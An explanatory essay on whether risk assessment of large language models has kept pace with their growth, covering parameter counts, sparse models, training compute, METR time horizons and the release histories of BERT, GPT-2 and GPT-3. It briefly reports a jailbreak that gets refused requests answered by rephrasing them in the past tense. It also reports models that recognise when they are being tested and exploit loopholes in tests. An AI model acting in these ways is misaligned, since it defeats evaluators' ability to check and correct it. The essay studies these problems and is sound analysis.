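# Has risk assessment kept pace with the scaling of large language models?

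## The question, and what an answer requires

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict what text comes next. Such models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, and companies have built ever larger ones since 2018. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (March 2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues wrote that institutions were "seemingly competing to produce ever larger LMs" (language models). They asked "whether enough thought has been put into the potential risks" and into ways of reducing them. Their main concerns were the energy that training consumes, the prejudices in internet text, and people's readiness to find meaning in machine-made prose.

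The question is hard to answer without a standard for how much risk assessment is enough. A company can run hundreds of tests on a model and still assess it too little, if it tests for the wrong harms or gets the results after launch. A company can also assess a model more than it needs to, for example by setting up a safety board for one that can barely finish a sentence.

### What a language model is

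Bender and colleagues define a language model by its training task, which is to estimate how likely each possible next character, word or longer string is, given the preceding text. After "The ferry leaves at", for example, "noon" should score much higher than "purple". Some models instead predict missing text from the words on both sides of it. Claude Shannon proposed the idea in 1949, and by the early 1980s engineers were using language models in speech recognisers, only to help choose between candidate transcriptions.

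A modern model stores what it learns in its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the model makes predictions, and software compares each one with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next. The models of 2018 had hundreds of millions of parameters, while the largest now have trillions. Nobody sets these numbers by hand, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output, so assessors learn about a model mostly by testing how it behaves.

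The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining, in which developers train the model on a broad body of text without a particular use in mind. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers commit these resources because the later stages then require far fewer. Bender and colleagues describe an early example in which ELMo, a pretrained model, was added to a program for working out who did what to whom in a sentence. With ELMo, the program scored as well after training on 1% of the labelled examples as it did without ELMo after training on 10%.

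A developer can adapt a pretrained model in several ways. Fine-tuning means training it further on a smaller collection of material from one field, such as medicine. Reinforcement learning means rewarding the model for good outputs and penalising bad ones. Sometimes a few worked examples in the request are enough. The developer may then add other software, such as a web browser, a memory or a filter for harmful content, and the resulting system can act on a computer as well as write. ChatGPT, for instance, is a product that combines several models, including GPT-5, with an interface and tools.

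All this makes a pretrained model harder to assess than a product with one use. The speech recogniser's language model could fail in one way that mattered, by helping to pick the wrong word. A general-purpose model may summarise court filings for one customer and repair software for the next. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compare AI practice with established risk standards and report that safety standards start from a product's intended use. The assessor is supposed to write down what the product is for, where it will operate, who will use it and how they might foreseeably misuse it. A maker of hospital infusion pumps can do this, but the developer of a general-purpose model mostly can't, because other firms adapt the model and build it into products the developer has never seen, and because the model's abilities vary with the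 wording of the request and the tools attached.

Small changes in how a request is worded can make a test result unreliable. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got a model to answer harmful requests it was trained to refuse by putting them in the past tense. A tester who had tried only the present tense would have reported that the model behaved well. When many products use the same model, a fault in it can appear in all of them.

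A successful demonstration proves that a model can do something dangerous, but a failed one may only mean that the tester didn't find the right approach. *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, an introduction to one method of estimating AI risk, therefore treats observed dangers as a lower bound on the real ones. That seems logically right, but it leaves open how much greater the real dangers are.

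### The steps of a risk assessment

Risk assessment means identifying what harm a model could do, estimating how likely and how severe that harm is, and judging whether the risk is acceptable. A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a frequent minor harm and a rare disaster can both deserve attention.

Ziosi and colleagues sketch a case that shows the order of the work. The hazard is that criminal groups with moderate resources use a model to collect email addresses, write malware and compose convincing messages, then hold small companies' data to ransom. After identifying this hazard, the assessors estimate how many more attacks would occur, how many more would succeed and how much the victims would lose, given that the model saves the criminals time and expertise. They compare the estimate with a standard of acceptable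 risk. Someone then decides whether to release the model, restrict access to it, hold it back or add safeguards. If the decision is to add safeguards, the assessors estimate the risk again with those in place. The developer discloses the evidence and reasoning. After release, it monitors what criminals do with the model and checks the forecast against that.

In this scheme, the standard is set before anyone estimates the risk, because a company that has just spent a fortune on a product and seen its test results is badly placed to decide how much danger the public should tolerate.

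Aviation has a safety standard that is fixed in advance. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator to aircraft makers, sorts failures by severity and sets an allowable probability for each grade. A failure that causes passengers physical distress, possibly with injuries, may happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. A failure that kills many people may happen at most about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may be able to cause one. The one-in-a-billion limit dates back to the 1988 edition of the guidance, so a company designing an airliner today knew the limit before it started.

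Nobody can test-fly an aircraft for a billion hours, which is over 100,000 years. Manufacturers support the claim by analysing how separate failures could combine, and by using tests and engineering judgement. The FAA warns that a calculation alone is generally not enough.

Developers of the most capable language models, by contrast, mostly write their own standards, and Ziosi and colleagues find that they usually define these as levels of capability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a technical workshop, objects that such methods establish whether a capability exists without estimating how probable or severe the resulting harm would be. In the ransomware case, crossing such a threshold would show that the model can write the malicious software, but not how many firms would lose money or how much, which is what the public cares about.

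The comparison is a little unfair to AI developers, because aircraft makers have long operating experience to draw on, while for some AI risks no historical data exist. But even the FAA doesn't always use probabilities. It could not define suitable scenarios for some of the equipment used in emergency evacuations, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. An industry can therefore have a standard set in advance by someone else even when it lacks good probability estimates.

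### Five criteria for keeping pace

Assessment could fall behind the models at any of these steps, and in quite different ways. Five criteria distinguish these failures: coverage, validity, time, consequence and disclosure.

Coverage concerns whether assessors looked for the right risks. They will seldom find a harm that nobody thought to look for, or one that takes longer to build up than the test lasts. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Records showed that ChatGPT had given harmful advice over months of separate chats, whereas many controls on model behaviour are judged on short exchanges.

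An assessment can look for the right thing and still measure it badly. Validity is the degree to which test results predict behaviour in use, and Bengio and colleagues report a case in which standard tests lacked it. Models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on those tests as more reliable models. Governments that disagree about how to regulate AI seem to agree that this is a problem. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, describes an emerging consensus across jurisdictions that an evaluation gap exists and needs closing promptly.

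Results also have to be ready before the decision they bear on, and a developer makes several decisions about one model: whether to train it, let its own staff use it, offer it to the public, and perhaps publish its parameters, after which nobody can recall it. The most advanced systems are often used inside the company first, so an assessment finished just before the public launch may already be late. An assessment can also become outdated. *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* acknowledges that, even with the method it recommends, AI may advance faster than assessors can work.

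The criterion of consequence requires that a bad result can change the decision. Results sometimes do change decisions. In 2025, several developers released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The criterion would not be met if a company found that its model exceeded the limit and then raised the limit. Little prevented this at the start of 2026, when Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before a model's release, the developer's decision to accept a risk.

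Disclosure means that people outside the company can examine the evidence as well as the conclusion. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the company Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives the main conclusions but leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. Disclosure partly failed here, though openly. METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, but readers still have to take the argument largely on trust.

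A developer can do well on one of these criteria at the expense of another. Realistic tests tend to be slow and expensive, particularly when they need many qualified human participants, so better validity may mean slower assessment. Publishing the details of a test for weapons knowledge improves disclosure but may also give useful information to someone who would misuse it. A single score for "how well a company assesses risk" would therefore hide most of what readers want to know. It would also let strength on one criterion offset weakness on another, which is doubtful here because even excellent tests don't protect anyone if nobody is obliged to act on the results.

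### Why more assessment does not settle the matter

The amount of risk assessment has grown a great deal, but so has the amount needed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes tests of what models can do as now "almost ubiquitous", though it notes that they vary greatly in rigour. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage risk as their models improve. They also report that reliable testing before release became harder over the same period, because models more often recognised when they were being tested and exploited loopholes in the tests.

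The question is therefore whether assessment has kept pace with what the models can do. Size alone is a poor guide to capability, because recent gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Such changes can make a model more dangerous without adding parameters, and an assessment made beforehand no longer describes the model.

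Capability tests also become outdated as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from METR, concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR rates models by the length of task they can complete, counted in human working time. Early in 2026 Bengio and colleagues cited an estimate that this length was doubling about every seven months on software tasks, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the pace at four months. At the faster rate, models would take one year to catch up with a test set whose longest tasks are eight times as long as those they can complete today. METR has had to add much longer and more open-ended tasks.

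Better models have so far been little help in writing the tests. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were stronger at coding, where a computer can check the answer, than at tasks that call for judgement. That difference may not persist, but if it does, models will go on improving faster than the tools for assessing them, and people will have to make up the shortfall.

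Not every model needs every test. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues for weighing the information an evaluation would yield against the burden it imposes, and for beginning with less demanding methods such as multiple-choice questions. If a model convincingly fails an easy version of a task, it is unlikely to manage the real one, and the assessor may be able to stop there and turn to harms the model might cause. This reasoning holds if the task is easy enough and the tester has made a real effort to get the model to succeed. Otherwise, a failed test proves little.

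## Measuring how fast the models have grown

How quickly risk assessment has to improve depends on how quickly the models improve, and the common measures of their growth disagree widely. Researchers have measured the number of parameters in a model, the number it uses at any one moment, the amount of text it was trained on, the computation used to train it, what it can do, and the time until the next release.

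### Parameters

The usual measure of a model's size in 2021 was its total number of parameters. In the table below, the sizes and gigabyte figures up to Switch-C come from Bender and colleagues, except those for GPT-2. The GPT-2 figures and all the others come from the models' developers. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Model | First published | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training text |
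|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (large version) | October 2018 | 340 million | all | 16 GB |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | all | 40 GB |
| T5-XXL | October 2019 | 11 billion | all | 745 GB |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | all | 570 GB; 300 billion tokens processed |
| GShard | June 2020 | 600 billion | not listed | not listed |
| Switch-C | January 2021 | 1.57 trillion | not listed | 745 GB |
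| GPT-4 | March 2023 | not published | not published | not published |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | about 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion tokens |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion tokens |

From BERT to Switch-C, the parameter count rose by a factor of about 4,600 in 27 months. That is slightly more than twelve doublings, or one every 2.2 months. At that rate, a model would be 42 times as large after a year.

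The published totals stop rising after 2021, but they no longer include the main models of the leading American developers, so they can't show whether growth ended. OpenAI stopped publishing sizes with GPT-4, citing competition and safety when it withheld the model's size, training compute and data. Google gave a figure of 540 billion parameters for PaLM in 2022 but has given none for its main Gemini models, and Anthropic has never published one for Claude. OpenAI and Google do state the sizes of their open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can count after downloading them. The last three rows are all open-weight models from Chinese companies and may be a poor guide to the size of the largest models elsewhere.

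Even a published parameter count can be misleading. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, had only 66 million parameters, and Bender and colleagues observed that models compressed in such ways kept the original's performance and sometimes exceeded it. RoBERTa was almost the same size as BERT but learned from ten times as much text and did better on standard tests. Parameter counts are most misleading for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text.

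### How a sparse model uses its parameters

In an ordinary (dense) model, every token passes through every parameter. A sparse model has many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only one or a few of them. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) describes the design behind Switch-C, which sends each token to a single expert in each layer.

Before a token reaches such a layer, the model turns it into a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. A small component called the router multiplies this list by a table of its own parameters, which gives one score per expert. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the probabilities would be about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. Only the first expert processes the token, and the layer multiplies the result by 0.64 before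 passing it on.

Multiplying the output by 0.64 makes the router trainable. Training works by small adjustments, but choosing an expert is an all-or-nothing step. Because the probability scales the output, the training software can calculate whether a slightly higher or lower probability would have improved the prediction, and adjust the router accordingly. Earlier researchers had conjectured that a router needed to compare at least two experts on each token to learn, but Fedus and colleagues found that one was enough.

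Each expert can process only a fixed number of tokens, equal to its even share of the batch plus some slack. If 800 tokens arrive at four experts and the slack is 25%, each expert can take 250. Any further tokens skip the expert and continue unchanged to the next layer. To keep this rare, the developers add a penalty during training that is lowest when the router spreads tokens evenly. With four experts, the penalty is four times that minimum if the router confidently sends every token to the same one. In their experiments, fewer than 1% of tokens typically missed their expert.

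The router selects experts using learned patterns, and nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or chemistry. Later models use more than one expert at a time. DeepSeek-V3 selects eight of 256 for each token in each sparse layer, plus one that processes every token.

Switch-C has 2,048 experts in each layer, which hold most of its parameters. Fedus and colleagues compare it with T5-XXL, a dense model. Switch-C has 1,571 billion parameters, 143 times as many as T5-XXL's 11 billion. But T5-XXL performs about seven times as many operations to process one passage, 6.3 trillion compared with Switch-C's 890 billion.

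A dense model performs roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter per token. BERT therefore needs around 350 billion operations for a passage of 512 tokens, about the length Fedus and colleagues used. Switch-C needs about two and a half times as many, so while parameters grew 4,600-fold from BERT to Switch-C, computation per passage went through little more than one doubling in 27 months. GPT-3 has a ninth of Switch-C's parameters but needs about 179 trillion operations for the same passage, 200 times as many as Switch-C.

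Switch-C's extra parameters helped it predict text better than T5-XXL after the same number of training steps, with a seventh of the computation per passage. Fedus and colleagues argue that increasing the parameter count is worthwhile even when the amount of computation stays fixed. Their results also show the limits of adding parameters alone. Switch-XXL, which has a quarter of Switch-C's parameters but performs seven times as many operations per passage, predicted text only slightly better, yet it scored 89.6 on a reading-comprehension test, against Switch-C's 87.7. They describe the relationship between parameters, operations and performance on such tasks as "poorly understood".

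Active parameters are therefore a better guide than total parameters to how much computation a model does per token, and so to what it costs to run. Total parameters still determine how much memory the model needs. Kimi K2 does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 32 billion parameters, but running it requires storing a trillion. For an open-weight model, the memory requirement matters to an assessor because it affects who could run a copy without the developer's supervision.

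### Training compute

Active parameters leave out how long a model trained. Training compute includes this, and a simple formula gives a good approximation for pretraining:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active parameter per token. About two produce the prediction, and about four more work out how each parameter should change. For GPT-3, the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ operations. For DeepSeek-V3, it gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, roughly ten times as much. Using DeepSeek-V3's total parameters by mistake would give an answer 18 times too high.

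Outsiders have to estimate training compute for the models whose developers publish nothing about it. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% range of four- to sixfold a year. It lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 took five years earlier, which is close to the general trend.

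Fivefold a year is much slower than the 42-fold rate calculated from parameter counts, though the choice of starting point affects the comparison. BERT processed at most about 130 billion tokens in training, counting repeats, so by the formula its training took no more than 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations. GPT-3 took over a thousand times as much 19 months later, so growth before 2020 was at least as fast by this measure as by parameter count. BERT was cheap to train, however, and an industry can multiply a small budget more easily than a large one. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute for the largest deep-learning models of all kinds rose 300,000-fold in six years. That is a doubling about every four months, somewhat faster than the rate since 2020.

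Two other Epoch AI estimates help explain the fivefold growth. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, and the computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give slightly over five. Spending has kept rising so far. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, though such budgets also pay for research and for serving customers.

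One source of growth in compute, longer training runs, may be close to its limit. Epoch AI finds that training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, and argues that runs of more than nine months make little economic sense because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. On current trends, frontier developers would reach nine months around 2027. Compute would then grow more slowly unless developers added chips faster.

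### Why institutions expected size to pay

Companies had some reason to expect a return on this spending. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many models of different sizes and measured the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss followed a power law, falling by about 5% with each doubling of the parameters, as long as data and compute did not hold the model back. It also followed power laws for the amount of data and for compute, over several orders of magnitude.

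Doubling a model's size brought only a 5% improvement, but scaling was attractive because the gain was predictable, which is rare for a research investment. Before paying for a far more expensive model, a developer could train a few small ones, plot the results and extend the line to estimate how well the larger one would predict text.

The study also recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Fedus and colleagues took this as support for training large models on relatively little data, and GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

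The recommendation turned out to be wrong. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., DeepMind, 2022) drew on training runs of over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, so that ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. The team tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives the two models similar compute, 5.9 × 10²³ operations for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher.

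Chinchilla would look like a step backwards if progress were measured by parameters. Developers quickly moved to training on more text. Kimi K2 was trained on about 50 times as many tokens as GPT-3 and has fewer than a fifth as many active parameters. Data volume is not a good measure by itself either, because a trillion tokens of textbooks counts the same as a trillion tokens of advertising. It also doesn't indicate whether the text includes, for instance, instructions for making a nerve agent.

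Scaling laws have a more serious gap for risk assessors. They predict a model's average error over a large body of text, but nobody can reliably tell which new abilities a lower error will bring. A developer could have known roughly how well its next model would predict text without knowing whether the model could write a working cyberattack.

### Gains that size does not capture

Reinforcement learning, one of the later stages of training, works particularly well where software can check the answer. The model attempts a mathematics problem or programming task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to correct results. Developers have used this method to produce reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate work before they answer. Users can often get a better answer from the same reasoning model by letting it compute for longer.

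DeepSeek's models show how much this can add. The company made its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, by further training the pretrained model behind DeepSeek-V3. Both have 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. In DeepSeek's own tests on a 2024 US school mathematics competition, V3 got 39% of the problems right and R1 got 80%. Parameter counts don't reflect that improvement, and neither does the compute formula if it includes only the pretraining tokens. No measure of training covers the extra computation R1 does when it answers.

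Broader measures of ability also show the change. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, while models without reasoning training have improved by 6 points a year. The points have no natural unit, so ability is not necessarily growing 2.3 times as fast in absolute terms. Epoch AI also cautions that the acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and may be weaker elsewhere. Progress may have sped up again within at least one company. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate of the increase, but its cause is uncertain.

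### Measuring what models can do

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability in a unit that people can interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Models usually finish several times faster than people, so the time horizon is not how long a model can work unattended.

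To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Then it runs the model on the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve for the probability of success, p, on a task that takes a human t minutes:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here α reflects the model's general strength and β how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. If α is 4.2 and β is 0.7, the 50% horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. Requiring 80% success shortens the horizon to 16 minutes.

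METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), a revision with 228 tasks, gives GPT-4 (2023) a horizon of under four minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) reached an hour, and GPT-5 (August 2025) reached about three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) reached 5 hours 20 minutes, with a margin of error from under three hours to over twelve. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, horizons grow tenfold a year, twice as fast as training compute in proportional terms.

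The trend is more reliable than the exact hours. In the January task set, METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of growth. When METR revised its set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the estimates for GPT-4 dropped and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by half.

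*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside check of the calculations, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

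Another objection is that equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The criticism applies mainly to the growth between GPT-4 and early 2025, because the best models have had horizons above 30 minutes since then, and in that range difficulty increases with human time in a way close to what METR assumed. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth is exponential.

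The strongest evidence against reading the horizons literally comes from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents data on how the company's own researchers use coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks of two to four hours without help. They managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs models. These results suggest a 50% horizon of a few hours, perhaps a tenth of what METR measured for the best public models.

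Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a far larger gap at 80% success. Extrapolating METR's chart to September 2026 gives 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. That would put the internal figure at about 12 minutes. Part of the gap comes from using an extrapolated METR figure rather than a measured one. Part may also come from impossible requests, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of the tasks people delegate can't be done at all, no model could complete 80% of them.

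But some of the gap is surely real. METR says its tasks are "cleaner" than paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that its human times resemble those of a new hire who doesn't know the project. An experienced employee would be quicker, so the same job would count as a shorter task. Time horizons seem to be a good measure of how fast models are improving at well-defined technical work, but a poor measure of how much of a particular person's job a model can do.

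### Time between releases

Release dates can be compared without testing the models, and they show how long assessors have before the next model arrives. METR's page lists GPT-5 in August 2025 and five more numbered versions, up to GPT-5.5, by early May 2026, which is about one every seven weeks from one company. A time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and by May it had not published results for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

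The frequency of releases is a weak measure of how much the models have changed, because a new version may be a large advance or a minor adjustment. Frequent small releases might even make assessment easier, if each model differs little from one that testers already know.

### Which measure suits a judgement about risk

The best measure for judging risk is what a model can do on tasks resembling the harm in question, after a serious effort to get its best performance. An attacker who wants ransomware needs a model that can write it, whatever the model's size. METR's tasks include cybersecurity, so its trend is fairly good evidence of how fast cybersecurity risks are growing. It is much weaker evidence about biological weapons, where some of the difficulty lies in laboratory work, or about harm to a vulnerable person over months of conversation.

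The required success rate also depends on the harm. A hospital that lets a model adjust drug doses needs near-perfect reliability, so Naam's 12 minutes is more relevant there than METR's 27 hours. A criminal can often try again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed 97% of the time. But attempts are not really independent. On tasks of about an hour and a half to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed group, but that may be enough for an attacker who can choose among many targets.

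Ability has a serious drawback as a measure because nobody can test a model before it exists. Developers choose the training compute in advance, so compute can serve as an early warning that a model needs close examination, and some laws use it this way. Compute works best as a reason to start testing. A model below a compute limit may still be dangerous, particularly if its developer has added a lot of reinforcement learning or lets it work for a long time on each answer.

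## What was assessed before each release, from BERT to the sparse models of 2026

Google released BERT in October 2018 without publishing an assessment of the harm it might do. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reports the model's scores on eleven language tasks and compares design choices, but does not discuss misuse, prejudice or energy use.

Releasing a language model without a risk assessment was normal when BERT came out. BERT was better at classifying text than at writing it, so people did not expect it to be used to mass-produce fake news. But Bender and colleagues cite later research which found that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. If a company used such a model to sort job applications, this bias could harm disabled applicants without their knowledge.

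### GPT-2 and the staged release

Four months later, by contrast, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but withheld most of it, fearing that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It released a version with 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full model's 1.5 billion, and kept back the larger versions, the training code and the training text. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It also expected some other researchers to be able to reproduce the model, so withholding it could at most gain time.

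OpenAI turned the delay into a staged release, publishing a version with 355 million parameters in May 2019, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons for this approach: larger models tend to write more coherent text and are therefore easier to misuse, and what people learn from a smaller version can inform the decision about the next one.

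Four outside institutions studied GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still recognise the model's text after further training on a particular subject. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model. The scores were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said the small size of the last increase made it more inclined to publish the full model.

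So a test result did influence the decision, at least by the developer's account. But the reasoning has a weakness, because if a company compares each model only with the last one it published, every step can look small, no matter how much the models have changed overall.

Terrorism researchers at the fourth partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing, and the resulting models could generate propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI still published the full model, mainly because it had seen no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the smaller versions.

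That evidence came from monitoring forums where people organise disinformation and abuse. OpenAI's staff found discussion of misuse but no working tools, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to press coverage of GPT-2's announcement, which suggests that OpenAI's warning created some of the interest in misuse. They acknowledge that such monitoring would miss state-backed groups, and that several governments had experimented with the model.

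OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's writing with about 95% accuracy, in a test where half the passages were machine-written. On a real website the proportion would be much lower. If GPT-2 wrote 1% of a million posts and the detector misclassified 5% of each kind, it would catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 written by people. OpenAI concluded that the detector was not accurate enough to use alone and expected larger models to be harder to detect.

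Many researchers disliked how OpenAI had announced this. EFF, an American digital-rights group, objected in February 2019 that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks with nothing resembling a rigorous assessment, and had let a few journalists use the full model while refusing academics. Matt Gardner, a researcher quoted by The Next Web, knew of no researchers who had seen the full model. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, was among those who called the affair a fear-mongering publicity stunt.

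Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019) argued against keeping the model secret. In his view, restricting access is the only way society can protect itself from destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons. But he argued that deceptive technologies, such as Photoshop, lose most of their power once everybody knows what they can do, so the best protection is to spread that knowledge. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, also in The Gradient, took the opposite position because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

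EFF's complaint was fair at the time, but by November OpenAI had answered much of it with a long report, outside studies and the model itself. The charge that the delay was pointless is harder to dismiss. Researchers at Brown University had already published a similar model, and OpenAI said that others had released larger ones since August. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The last few months of delay probably protected hardly anyone, but they gave later developers an example to follow.

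Staged release has proved difficult to repeat. It only works if whatever is withheld for later stages stays secret, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the parameters of an image generator, Stable Diffusion, leaked 12 days after its developer began offering supervised access. The developer also chooses who tests the model early, and testers may keep quiet about bad results to avoid losing access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose the testers instead.

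### GPT-3 and Switch-C

MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that OpenAI considered the staged release worth repeating, but OpenAI handled its next model, GPT-3, differently. The paper that introduced it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), included a risk analysis, and OpenAI did not release the model's parameters.

OpenAI's analysis followed ordinary security practice. Its researchers continued to watch the forums and found few experiments with language models and no successful use of one. Professional threat analysts told them they had seen no discernible change in state-backed operations since GPT-2. One reason was that the models were unreliable. A disinformation bot that wrote nonsense 1% of the time would still need a person to check all its output. The researchers judged that low- and mid-skilled groups posed no immediate threat, but expected the threat to grow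 as models became more consistent.

They also tested for prejudice. They gave GPT-3 the beginning of a sentence, such as "The detective was a", and compared the probabilities of a male and a female word coming next. Male words were more likely for 83% of 388 occupations. To measure how much more likely, they averaged this quantity over all the occupations:

log(P(female) / P(male))

The average log ratio of female to male words was −1.11. If the logarithm is natural, male words were typically about three times as likely as female ones. Describing the worker as "competent" changed the average to −2.14, making male words about eight and a half times as likely, while "incompetent" barely changed it, to −1.15. In a separate test of GPT-3 and six smaller models, the words produced around "Black" were more negative than those around any other racial group in five of the seven models. The researchers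 called all these results preliminary. They cautioned that they had prompted the models to write about race, and that a passage about slavery, for instance, would score as negative.

None of these bias results had an obvious effect on the release. From June 2020 OpenAI let outsiders use GPT-3 only through its own servers, at first by invitation. It gave three reasons: this would bring in revenue, the model was too large for most others to run, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it. A company with no interest in safety might well have done the same for the first two reasons.

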